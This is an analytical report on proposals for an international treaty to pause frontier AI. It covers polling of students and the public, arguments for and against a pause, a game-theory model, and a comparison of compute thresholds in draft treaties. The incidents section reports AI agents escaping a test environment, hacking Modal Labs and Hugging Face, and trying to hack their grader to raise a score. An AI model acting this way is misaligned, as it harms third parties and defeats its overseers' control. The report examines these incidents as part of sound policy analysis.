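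The 63% chose an option that lets companies continue under supervision, so the figure does not show support for a pause. Elena Simperl, who co-directs King's College London's AI institute, went further in the university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), saying that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI". That fairly describes what people asked for, but two-thirds of them also considered slower development an acceptable trade-off. The study did not measure how much slowing they would accept.

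British students view AI more favourably than the general public does. Among students, 43% call it positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, though male students are more likely to say so (52%) than female students (just under 40%). Students also use AI more often, with 56% using it a few times a week, compared with 33% of the public, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026).

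Students are more pessimistic than the public about work. Sixty-two percent expect AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, compared with 44% of the public, and 34% expect it to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22%. Sixty percent think AI will have made the job market much tougher by the time today's students graduate. Still, 56% are excited about new job opportunities from AI. Some answers depend on how the question is asked. When students had to choose, 55% said AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates. But 51% agreed with a separate statement that it would create enough new jobs to make up for the losses, so at least 6% must have said both.

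### Are the young more worried than the old?

Polls of all adults usually include an age breakdown, but the results for people under 30 are a poor measure of student opinion because many of them have left university or never went.

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 70% of people under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over. Pointer says the younger group thinks the technology "should be slowed", but AP-NORC asked only about the pace of development.

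In a survey from 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found the opposite age pattern in views on the pace of AI development. Among adults under 30, 64% called it too fast and a third called it about right, the highest "about right" share of any age group. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, apparently describing the same survey, gives 79% "too fast" among people aged 65 or over. The summer's security incidents could explain why the figure for the young was higher in September, but they can hardly explain why the figure for older people was 19 points lower. Differences between the two pollsters' methods therefore probably account for much of the reversal.

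Fox News polls taken within a few months of each other found opposite age differences on two questions about AI. In December 2025, voters were asked to choose between a careful approach to developing AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose the careful approach. In early 2026, voters were asked whether the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that the older voters were more likely to say yes. Perhaps older voters respond more strongly to the mention of China, while younger ones are used to having AI around.

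The evidence that young Americans have become more negative about AI is much firmer. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question since 2021, when 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose to 39% in 2024 and 55% in June 2026. Among people 65 and over it was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 20 points to four in two years. Gallup also found that views of AI's effect on society worsened in 2026, particularly among young adults. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of February and March, 53% of people aged 18 to 29 rated AI negatively, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. The younger group had only 222 respondents and a margin of error of about seven points, but the 21-point gap is three times that.

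Worry about jobs is probably a large part of the reason. A Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI's effect on employment. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. In a separate poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had already lost a job because of AI.

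### What the campus protests were about

In May 2026, graduating students at the University of Central Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, when she called AI the next industrial revolution, and one person shouted "AI sucks". Fortune reported that days later, students at the University of Arizona booed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt when he told them that AI would shape the world.

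Booing is hard to interpret, but some students also made demands. ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026) describes protesters who wanted universities to stop using AI in grading, lesson planning and graduation ceremonies. At Columbia University, students and professors objected to an AI voice that read out graduates' names. Students at Northeastern University wanted their tuition fees back after discovering that some lecturers planned lessons with AI while the university punished students for using it in assignments. Protesters at the University of South Carolina opposed a $1.5 million partnership with OpenAI.

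A university could grant all of these demands without affecting the next frontier model, and Columbia could keep its AI voice even if governments halted all frontier training. The protesters' broader reasons were also mostly about present harms. One Columbia undergraduate complained that AI pollutes the environment, spreads misinformation and will "take our jobs". She did not mention people losing control of AI, though she may fear that too.

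| Complaint | Example | Who could act on it | What a halt to frontier training would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in teaching and ceremonies | Columbia's AI voice | The university | Nothing, since the software already exists |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | 62% of British students expect AI to replace over a quarter of these roles | Employers; governments, through taxes or retraining | It might prevent some later losses, but employers could still replace staff with existing models |
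| Danger from more capable AI | 35% of the Tsinghua and Peking students supported a worldwide pause | Governments, acting together | It would address the danger directly |

Fear for jobs is the complaint most likely to turn into support for a pause, because students who expect the next model to take their first job have a personal reason to stop it. But British students seem to prefer economic remedies. Fifty-five percent want companies that replace workers with AI to pay a tax that funds retraining, even if this slows adoption. Asked to choose between protecting jobs and encouraging businesses to adopt AI for growth, 50% of students chose jobs and 39% chose growth. Among the public, 22% chose growth.

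Many students who resent AI also depend on it. A Lumina Foundation and Gallup study cited by Fortune found that 57% of American college students use AI in their coursework at least weekly, including about a fifth who use it daily. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern, found that students feared AI would weaken their critical thinking but kept using it because they expected to fall behind classmates who did. AI companies describe their own race in much the same way. A student in this position might well refuse to give up AI alone but support a rule that binds everyone, so heavy use of AI doesn't show that students would oppose a pause.

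### Why campus groups can't speak for students

In these surveys, only Corvino and Li asked students about a pause, and no one asked about a treaty. The surveys therefore don't show what share of students in any country would support a treaty to pause AI.

Polls of campus AI safety groups would not show what students in general think. Students join these groups because AI already worries or fascinates them, and they then discuss its dangers with people who feel the same. Suppose a university has 20,000 students, of whom 200 belong to an AI safety group. If 90% of the members and 40% of everyone else support a treaty, support would be 40.5% across the university but 90% in a poll of the group.

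An open online poll can mislead almost as badly, because interested students are more likely to answer. If all 200 members in this example respond but only one in fifty of the others does, the poll will show 57% support even though there is no majority in favor. A student union vote has a similar weakness when turnout is low, even if every student is automatically a member.

A better survey would draw students at random from enrolment lists and follow up with those who don't reply. It would also need to ask about frontier training separately from AI in the classroom, and offer regulation as an alternative to a pause. Otherwise, students who are angry about AI grading might be counted as supporters of an international treaty.

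## Why some people want a binding treaty and others who share their worry do not

People can fear losing control of AI and still oppose a treaty to pause its development. The staff of MIRI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, all think a badly built AI system could cause a catastrophe. MIRI wants states to stop the training of more capable models, possibly for decades. Amodei wants companies to go more slowly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two sides disagree about how large the danger is, how long safety research will take, whether rival countries can trust each other, and what would be lost by halting.

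### The argument for a treaty

Campaigners put their case in many ways, but most versions have five steps:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. At the present pace, safety methods will not be ready in time.
3. Competition stops any one company or country from halting alone.
4. Voluntary promises give way under competition.
5. So only a binding agreement, with verification, will do.

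People who think the danger is imaginary reject the first step of the argument for a treaty, while worried opponents accept that the danger is real and mostly object to one of the later steps.

### What the incidents of 2026 say about the danger

Campaigners had to argue mainly from laboratory tests and thought experiments until July 2026, when they got a real case. On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

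Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that agents in a swarm sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring it. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

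A sceptic can reply that the incident was an ordinary engineering failure. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) blame "improperly designed" experiments and want legal rules for how companies develop and test their models. They point out that the companies had not yet released the models involved, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late. If better-isolated test environments would have prevented the attacks, governments have a much easier remedy than a treaty.

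But better isolation would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do, and MacCarthy and Beier themselves call alignment an unsolved technical problem. Amodei says that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. MacCarthy and Beier also cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases.

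The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents to their assigned task. They are much weaker evidence about human extinction, because these agents were trying to get a high test score, and nobody can calculate from that how a far more capable system would behave. A person who used to put the risk of catastrophe at 1% has reason to raise the figure, but the incidents do not settle whether to raise it to 2% or 20%. Some campaigners think governments already know enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who leads ControlAI, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

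### A year or two, or decades

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows it is getting closer, so he should brake now. Scher, who works at MIRI and helped draft its treaty, says that if American companies try to race ahead of China and then deal with safety, they will have only a couple of months to solve every problem they might need to solve.

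It is hard to tell when AI is about to become dangerous because tests of AI models are unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that rewording a test can greatly change a model's score, and that testers cannot anticipate every situation in which a model might cause harm. They quote the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The problem may be getting worse. OpenAI concedes in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

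Amodei objected to earlier calls for a pause because he thought nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and he believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities.

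So Amodei now accepts that the present pace is too fast, but he still disagrees with MIRI about how much time researchers need. A slowdown could give them a year or two, but not decades. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to assume that the company would find out in time.

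MIRI's estimate of decades is also a guess, because alignment is unsolved and nobody knows how long solving it will take. That uncertainty is an argument against any halt of fixed length, which would end on schedule whether or not the research had succeeded.

### The race as a two-country game

Scholefield and her co-authors give three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance probably requires cooperation. The harm from AI would cross borders. And states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

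The United States could perhaps pause briefly on its own without losing its lead. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, estimates that the United States leads China by several months. He adds that the lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress comes from following American advances and would end if those advances stopped. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, an opinion piece, also puts China's top models only months behind but concludes that a permanent American block would be unworkable. A lead of several months might allow a pause of similar length but not one lasting years, so anyone who wants a long halt needs China to take part.

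A simple game with invented numbers shows what each country would need to know about the other. Two countries each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 0. If one wins the race alone, it gets +10 and the other gets −10. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 0 on average.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if one country races and 20% if both do. The expected results are:

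- Racing against a rival that pauses: 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5
- Pausing against a rival that races: 0.85 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−100) = −23.5
- Racing against a rival that races: 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × (−100) = −20

The table also gives the results for risks of 5% and 7%.

| Risk if one races / both race | Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 20% | Pause | 0 | −23.5 |
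| 15% / 20% | Race | −6.5 | −20 |
| 5% / 7% | Pause | 0 | −14.5 |
| 5% / 7% | Race | +4.5 | −7 |

With the higher risks, each country does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both sides want the same outcome but each needs assurance that the other will pause. With these payoffs, a country does better by pausing if it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that its rival will pause too. Verification can solve most of this problem. Once inspectors have shown each government that the other is complying, neither gains by cheating, because cheating would turn a result of 0 into −6.5.

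With the lower risks, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get −7 each, although both would have preferred a mutual pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes, and inspection alone cannot solve it, because a government that learns its rival has paused will race and get +4.5. The treaty would also need to make cheating worse than pausing. Suppose that whenever inspectors catch a country cheating, they do so early enough for its rival to start racing too, so the cheating country gets −7. Cheating is then worse on average than pausing once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 39%.

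One game becomes the other when the risk a lone racer faces reaches one in eleven, or about 9%. Two governments with the same intelligence reports and the same payoffs can therefore be playing different games if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 15%. In that case the less worried government races, and the worried one does too, because racing gets it −20 and holding back gets it −23.5. Better inspectors would make no difference. Campaigners would have to convince the less worried government that the risk is higher, or other states would have to offer it something or threaten it. Donald Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), which suggests that his government thinks it is playing the low-risk game.

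Scher in effect argues that the high-risk game describes the real situation. He says that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but one that expected to control its superintelligence would still see an advantage in building it.

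The game leaves out the benefits of AI, since two countries that race without a catastrophe get no more than two that pause. If successful development also brings each country some benefit, such as new medicines, racing together beats pausing together once that benefit is worth more than about 7.5 at a 7% risk of catastrophe, or more than 25 at a 20% risk. Anyone who thinks the benefits are that large will not want the treaty even if China signs it and keeps to it.

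Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and his view that authoritarian states must not build it first. Only the last would no longer apply if China also stopped. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's answer would show whether he opposes the treaty itself or only thinks it infeasible, a problem that better verification might solve.

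### Voluntary pauses and broken pledges

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, the clearest example of a company abandoning such a promise. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But a promise to pause would be most useful to everyone else when the race is close.

OpenAI has paused work on its models more than once. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. It later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

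Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the start of pretraining (the text-prediction stage) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic said it would wait longer if its security and safety measures were still inadequate in January, and it continued small-scale research in the meantime.

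Opponents of a treaty can cite these pauses as proof that companies will stop without one. But each company decided for itself when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again, and both kept releasing frontier models, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and sold shares to the public for the first time.

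The record is therefore one abandoned pledge and at least three short pauses. It suggests that companies can restrain themselves for weeks at a time, in a year when, as Alberto notes, OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of everyone else. It does not support the claim that voluntary restraint always fails. But neither company has yet had to choose between breaking a promise to wait and spending a year watching a rival overtake it, and a long voluntary pause would probably force that choice.

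### From promises to a treaty

A single American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together, so none of them would lose ground to the others by obeying. It could also come sooner than a treaty. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow, and a treaty would need several of them to agree. But a national law would not address competition with China, which is why Westover treats domestic limits as a stopgap while governments try to negotiate an international ban.

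Supporters also have to show that states can agree to give up something valuable. Scher's precedents include the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He uses them only to show that an AI treaty would not be unprecedented, and he lists where the comparison with AI fails. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. AI models also become more dangerous as they become more useful, and people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nerve gas.

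The money at stake is also much greater. Scher puts the market for ozone-destroying chemicals at about $10 billion at the time of the protocol, and the stock market value of Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. A market's size and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, but Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

Even if all five steps hold, they justify a binding agreement but not necessarily a halt. Scholefield and her co-authors propose a treaty under which development above a compute threshold could continue with rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. A treaty could also limit the pace of development. Supporters of an immediate pause have to rely on the further claim that safety methods are far from ready, which many people who share their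 worry don't accept.

### What worried people want instead of a halt

Amodei's November essay has the most detailed list, with five principles for legislation that Mynavi News summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit the model. Independent evaluators would work inside the company. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Authorities could block the training or deployment of models that did not meet safety standards matched to their capabilities.

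Others would give the government a smaller role. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a hands-off approach is unlikely to work, but thinks private organisations can do much of the work of verifying companies' safety claims. He rejects licensing modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration because he doubts that one agency could understand every risk of such a general technology, or resist pressure from the industry and its enemies.

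One popular way to enforce standards is the safety case. Westover describes this as requiring a company to argue convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to halt development if outside auditors are not convinced, which would seem to limit a pause to where it is needed. He objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Since there would be great pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve weak arguments and companies to continue dangerous development with "a stamp of approval". Safety cases would also come late, since a dangerous method that a company developed safely in its own laboratory could still be stolen.

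If Westover is right about the state of the science, strict auditors would reject every case and so bring about a pause, while lenient ones would change very little. Scholefield and her co-authors describe a related dispute over the burden of proof. Some researchers want tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, while others want developers to give positive evidence that it is safe. When nobody can prove either, training continues under the first rule and stops under the second.

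Outside evaluators could help auditors by seeing how a company behaves between audits. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI made the same commitment. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also can only report what they see, so someone else needs the power to act on their reports.

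In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The signatories' reasoning, which The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises as the claim that no single company or country can slow down alone, is close to that of the treaty campaigners. However, the article notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz endorses the request in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it is for mechanisms to use later, not for a change of pace now.

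Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it became, according to Axios, the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. If Amodei wants governments to be able to pause frontier AI but not to do so yet, that call is compatible with his view that a pause would be undesirable.

In his September essay, he proposes three steps. Companies would first accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. This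 is awkward because he would be asking China to cooperate on limiting the pace of AI development while working to keep it behind.

His proposed speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. If a company produced a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would mean using an older model to help with about half the work on each new one, but the work would not stop.

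Critics consider this far too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice, because the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted contained none of them. Westover would consider a longer wait of six months, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on the computing power companies use for such research. These are stricter versions of the kind of rule Amodei proposed, and a long enough wait would amount to a pause.

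OpenAI has proposed thresholds instead of waiting periods. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each level of capability, which OpenAI would measure partly by perplexity, a metric based on how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The idea builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). At the first threshold, developers would have to stop until they could show that they can reliably monitor their models. In that respect the proposal resembles PauseAI's, but OpenAI would set the threshold somewhere above the capability of today's models, while PauseAI sets it below.

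### The harm a successful pause could do

Some critics would object to a pause even if every country complied. Their best-known worry is overhang, a jump in capability that could follow the pause because chips and methods had accumulated during it. The Mint piece raises a similar concern about regulators holding back several generations of finished models. Its author argues that societies adapt best to gradual improvement and that a sudden release would "unleash chaos".

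*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper of October 2026, uses a mathematical model that separates the danger of keeping an AI model of a given capability, which grows with every month, from the danger of each step to a more capable one. In its example, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.0282 to the accumulated risk, because the early AI model is not very dangerous to keep. The pause later avoids 0.201 of risk, because computing power keeps growing during it and the laboratory then moves more quickly through the stages at which keeping an AI model is dangerous. If the pause begins later, the laboratory spends the 12 months with a more dangerous AI model. The added and avoided risks are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total risk.

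In this example, overhang makes an early pause safer. This assumes that danger grows only in proportion to speed, so that going twice as fast for half as long is no riskier. If people can't test AI models or adapt to them at that speed, danger grows faster than speed does, and catching up quickly could add risk. The model therefore can't show that overhang is harmless, but it does give supporters a reason to want a pause early. Their treaty could reduce the overhang by limiting new chips or by lifting the restrictions in stages.

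A pause would also lead to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Whether a pause is still worth it depends on how long it lasts and how much it reduces the risk from AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths and that a pause delays it by one year. Then 30 million more people would die, about 0.4% of the world's population. In expected lives, the pause would be worth it if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a 30-year pause would have to reduce the risk by about 11 points. The medical objection to a short pause is therefore fairly weak for anyone who takes extinction seriously,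 but the objection to an open-ended pause is strong.

A pause would probably do less medical harm than in this example, because pause proposals such as PauseAI's would allow narrow medical AI, and doctors and companies could go on finding uses for existing models. The financial losses might come sooner. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Investors who paid for future models would lose money when governments banned them, and so would many people's pension funds. Supporters can reply that a catastrophe would cause greater losses, but those from a pause would be certain and immediate.

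Some people fear those who would enforce a treaty more than they fear the technology. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, warns that state control of frontier AI could lead to a "self-entrenching" concentration of power and leave the technology with intelligence agencies or political appointees. The Mint piece likewise expects "great power" for the few people with access to models that the public can't use. This objection is weaker against a complete halt, because nobody would train the more powerful models. It applies fully to the proposals Scholefield and her co-authors review in which a single international laboratory would keep developing models that nobody else could have.

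Even a complete halt would give power to the states that ran the inspections and decided when the pause should end. If the United States and China led the enforcement, as MIRI proposes, smaller countries would have good reason to ask what would protect them from a deal between the two. Supporters can reply that a race also concentrates power in whichever company or country wins it, and that the winner need not answer to any government, whereas an inspectorate can answer to many.

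Lastly, a pause could cut safety researchers off from the systems they most need to understand. If studying the models of 2023 was like studying bacteria, researchers in a long pause might spend years on today's models and learn little about the dangerous ones. Supporters can reply by quoting Amodei, who calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. Researchers have plenty to study for now, but it is unclear how much of their work would still apply to a superintelligence. The harm to safety research would grow with the length of the pause, and it would be greater under MIRI's treaty than under a limit on training alone, because MIRI would also restrict some of the research.

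## What the treaty would prohibit, and until when

A treaty to pause AI has to define the training it forbids and the conditions for ending the ban. Four published texts do both. The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal is a short list of demands. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a full treaty that bans the use of large models as well as their training. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommended in 2025, allows training to continue unless auditors object. MIRI published the longest draft in November 2025, and its *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same limits in plainer words.

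| | PauseAI | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a general model that is too large, uses too much compute or is likely to be too capable | Developing, possessing or using a system that took too much compute, or any human-level system | Developing a model above a compute threshold, if an audit then finds unacceptable risk | Any training run that uses too much compute, including further training of old models |
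| Threshold | Ban above 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or GPT-4's capabilities; approval needed above, for example, 10^9 parameters | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | No number; safety institutes choose it | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training; approval needed above 10^22 |
| Exemptions | Narrow AI | None for narrow AI | None, even for an international laboratory | Case by case, for example for medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
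| Deciding body | A new international AI safety agency | A yearly conference of member states, and an agency they would negotiate later | A network of national AI safety institutes | A technical body, over which the United States and China each have a veto |
| Exit condition | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build such systems safely | Institutes clear each model separately | None fixed; suggestions include a consensus that alignment methods work |

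### PauseAI's three tests

Under PauseAI's proposal, a general model exceeds the limit if it meets any of three criteria: it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or it is likely to be more capable than GPT-4.

The first two tests catch different models, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1.2 trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter used per token, training takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model breaks the size limit but not the compute limit. A model that uses all of its 150 billion parameters for every token is under the size limit, but training it on the same text takes 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, which breaks the compute limit.

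The third test covers developers who surpass GPT-4 with less of both. It comes closest to what campaigners fear, but it is also the hardest to apply. Scholefield and her co-authors note that PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of the limit may be hard to enforce. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities, and limits compute instead only because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

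Below the level the treaty prohibits, an international agency would have to approve each training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example of this threshold, which is tiny by current standards. Training a model of that size on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about three and a half days on a single H100, so an agency that used this threshold would spend much of its time reviewing student projects.

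PauseAI's exemption for narrow AI is easy to apply to an image-recognition system, but many specialised products are general language models with some extra training. A medical assistant of this kind can usually also write software, so the exemption would have to depend on what a model can do, not what it is sold for. MIRI's proposal has no general exemption, but its technical body could authorise particular activities, if necessary above the usual limit and under supervision. Miotti's draft defines AI so broadly, and has so few exceptions, that it would outlaw a weather model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

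### How to calculate a threshold

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. With 10,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

- 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The table gives the time it takes to reach each of the limits in the four texts, at the same speed per chip.

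| Limit | Whose limit | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti, regulation | 2 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI, approval | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI, ban on further training | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI and Miotti, ban | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI, ban | 50 years | 10 months | 29 days |

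The number of useful operations a chip performs is quite uncertain. An H100 can in theory perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the theoretical speed. MIRI assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% efficiency, which it calls realistic but optimistic, and on that basis 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The times in the table are about two and a half times as long. An inspector who knew only how many chips a company had and how long they had run could therefore misjudge the amount of computation by a similar factor.

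The treaty also has to define which operations count. MIRI would count the higher of the total number of operations and their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Without a conversion rule, a company could claim that an enormous training run contained almost no FLOP as the draft defines it.

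### Why the limits differ so much

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, including some that deal only with verification. Only four specify a compute limit, with outright bans starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The paper lists a ban at 10^27 FLOP under Miotti's name, but that threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in his 2023 treaty, so it evidently comes from another proposal. That proposal also limits each developer's training speed to 10^19 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, which would give other countries time to react.

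The European Union and the United States have used similar thresholds for much milder rules. Scholefield and her co-authors point out that the EU's AI Act starts to treat a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, the level at which PauseAI would prohibit training. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers only to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

None of these limits is set at a level known to be dangerous. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of MIRI's treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which describes its numbers as best guesses. MIRI chose 10^24 because it expects models below that level to be safe with 2025 methods, and to leave some margin for better methods. That limit is below the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent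 for a limit below what countries already have. Under that treaty, the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of warships.

The margin would not last long if methods kept improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began. To keep capabilities level, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips could reach in under ten weeks. MIRI therefore proposes restricting research as well as training.

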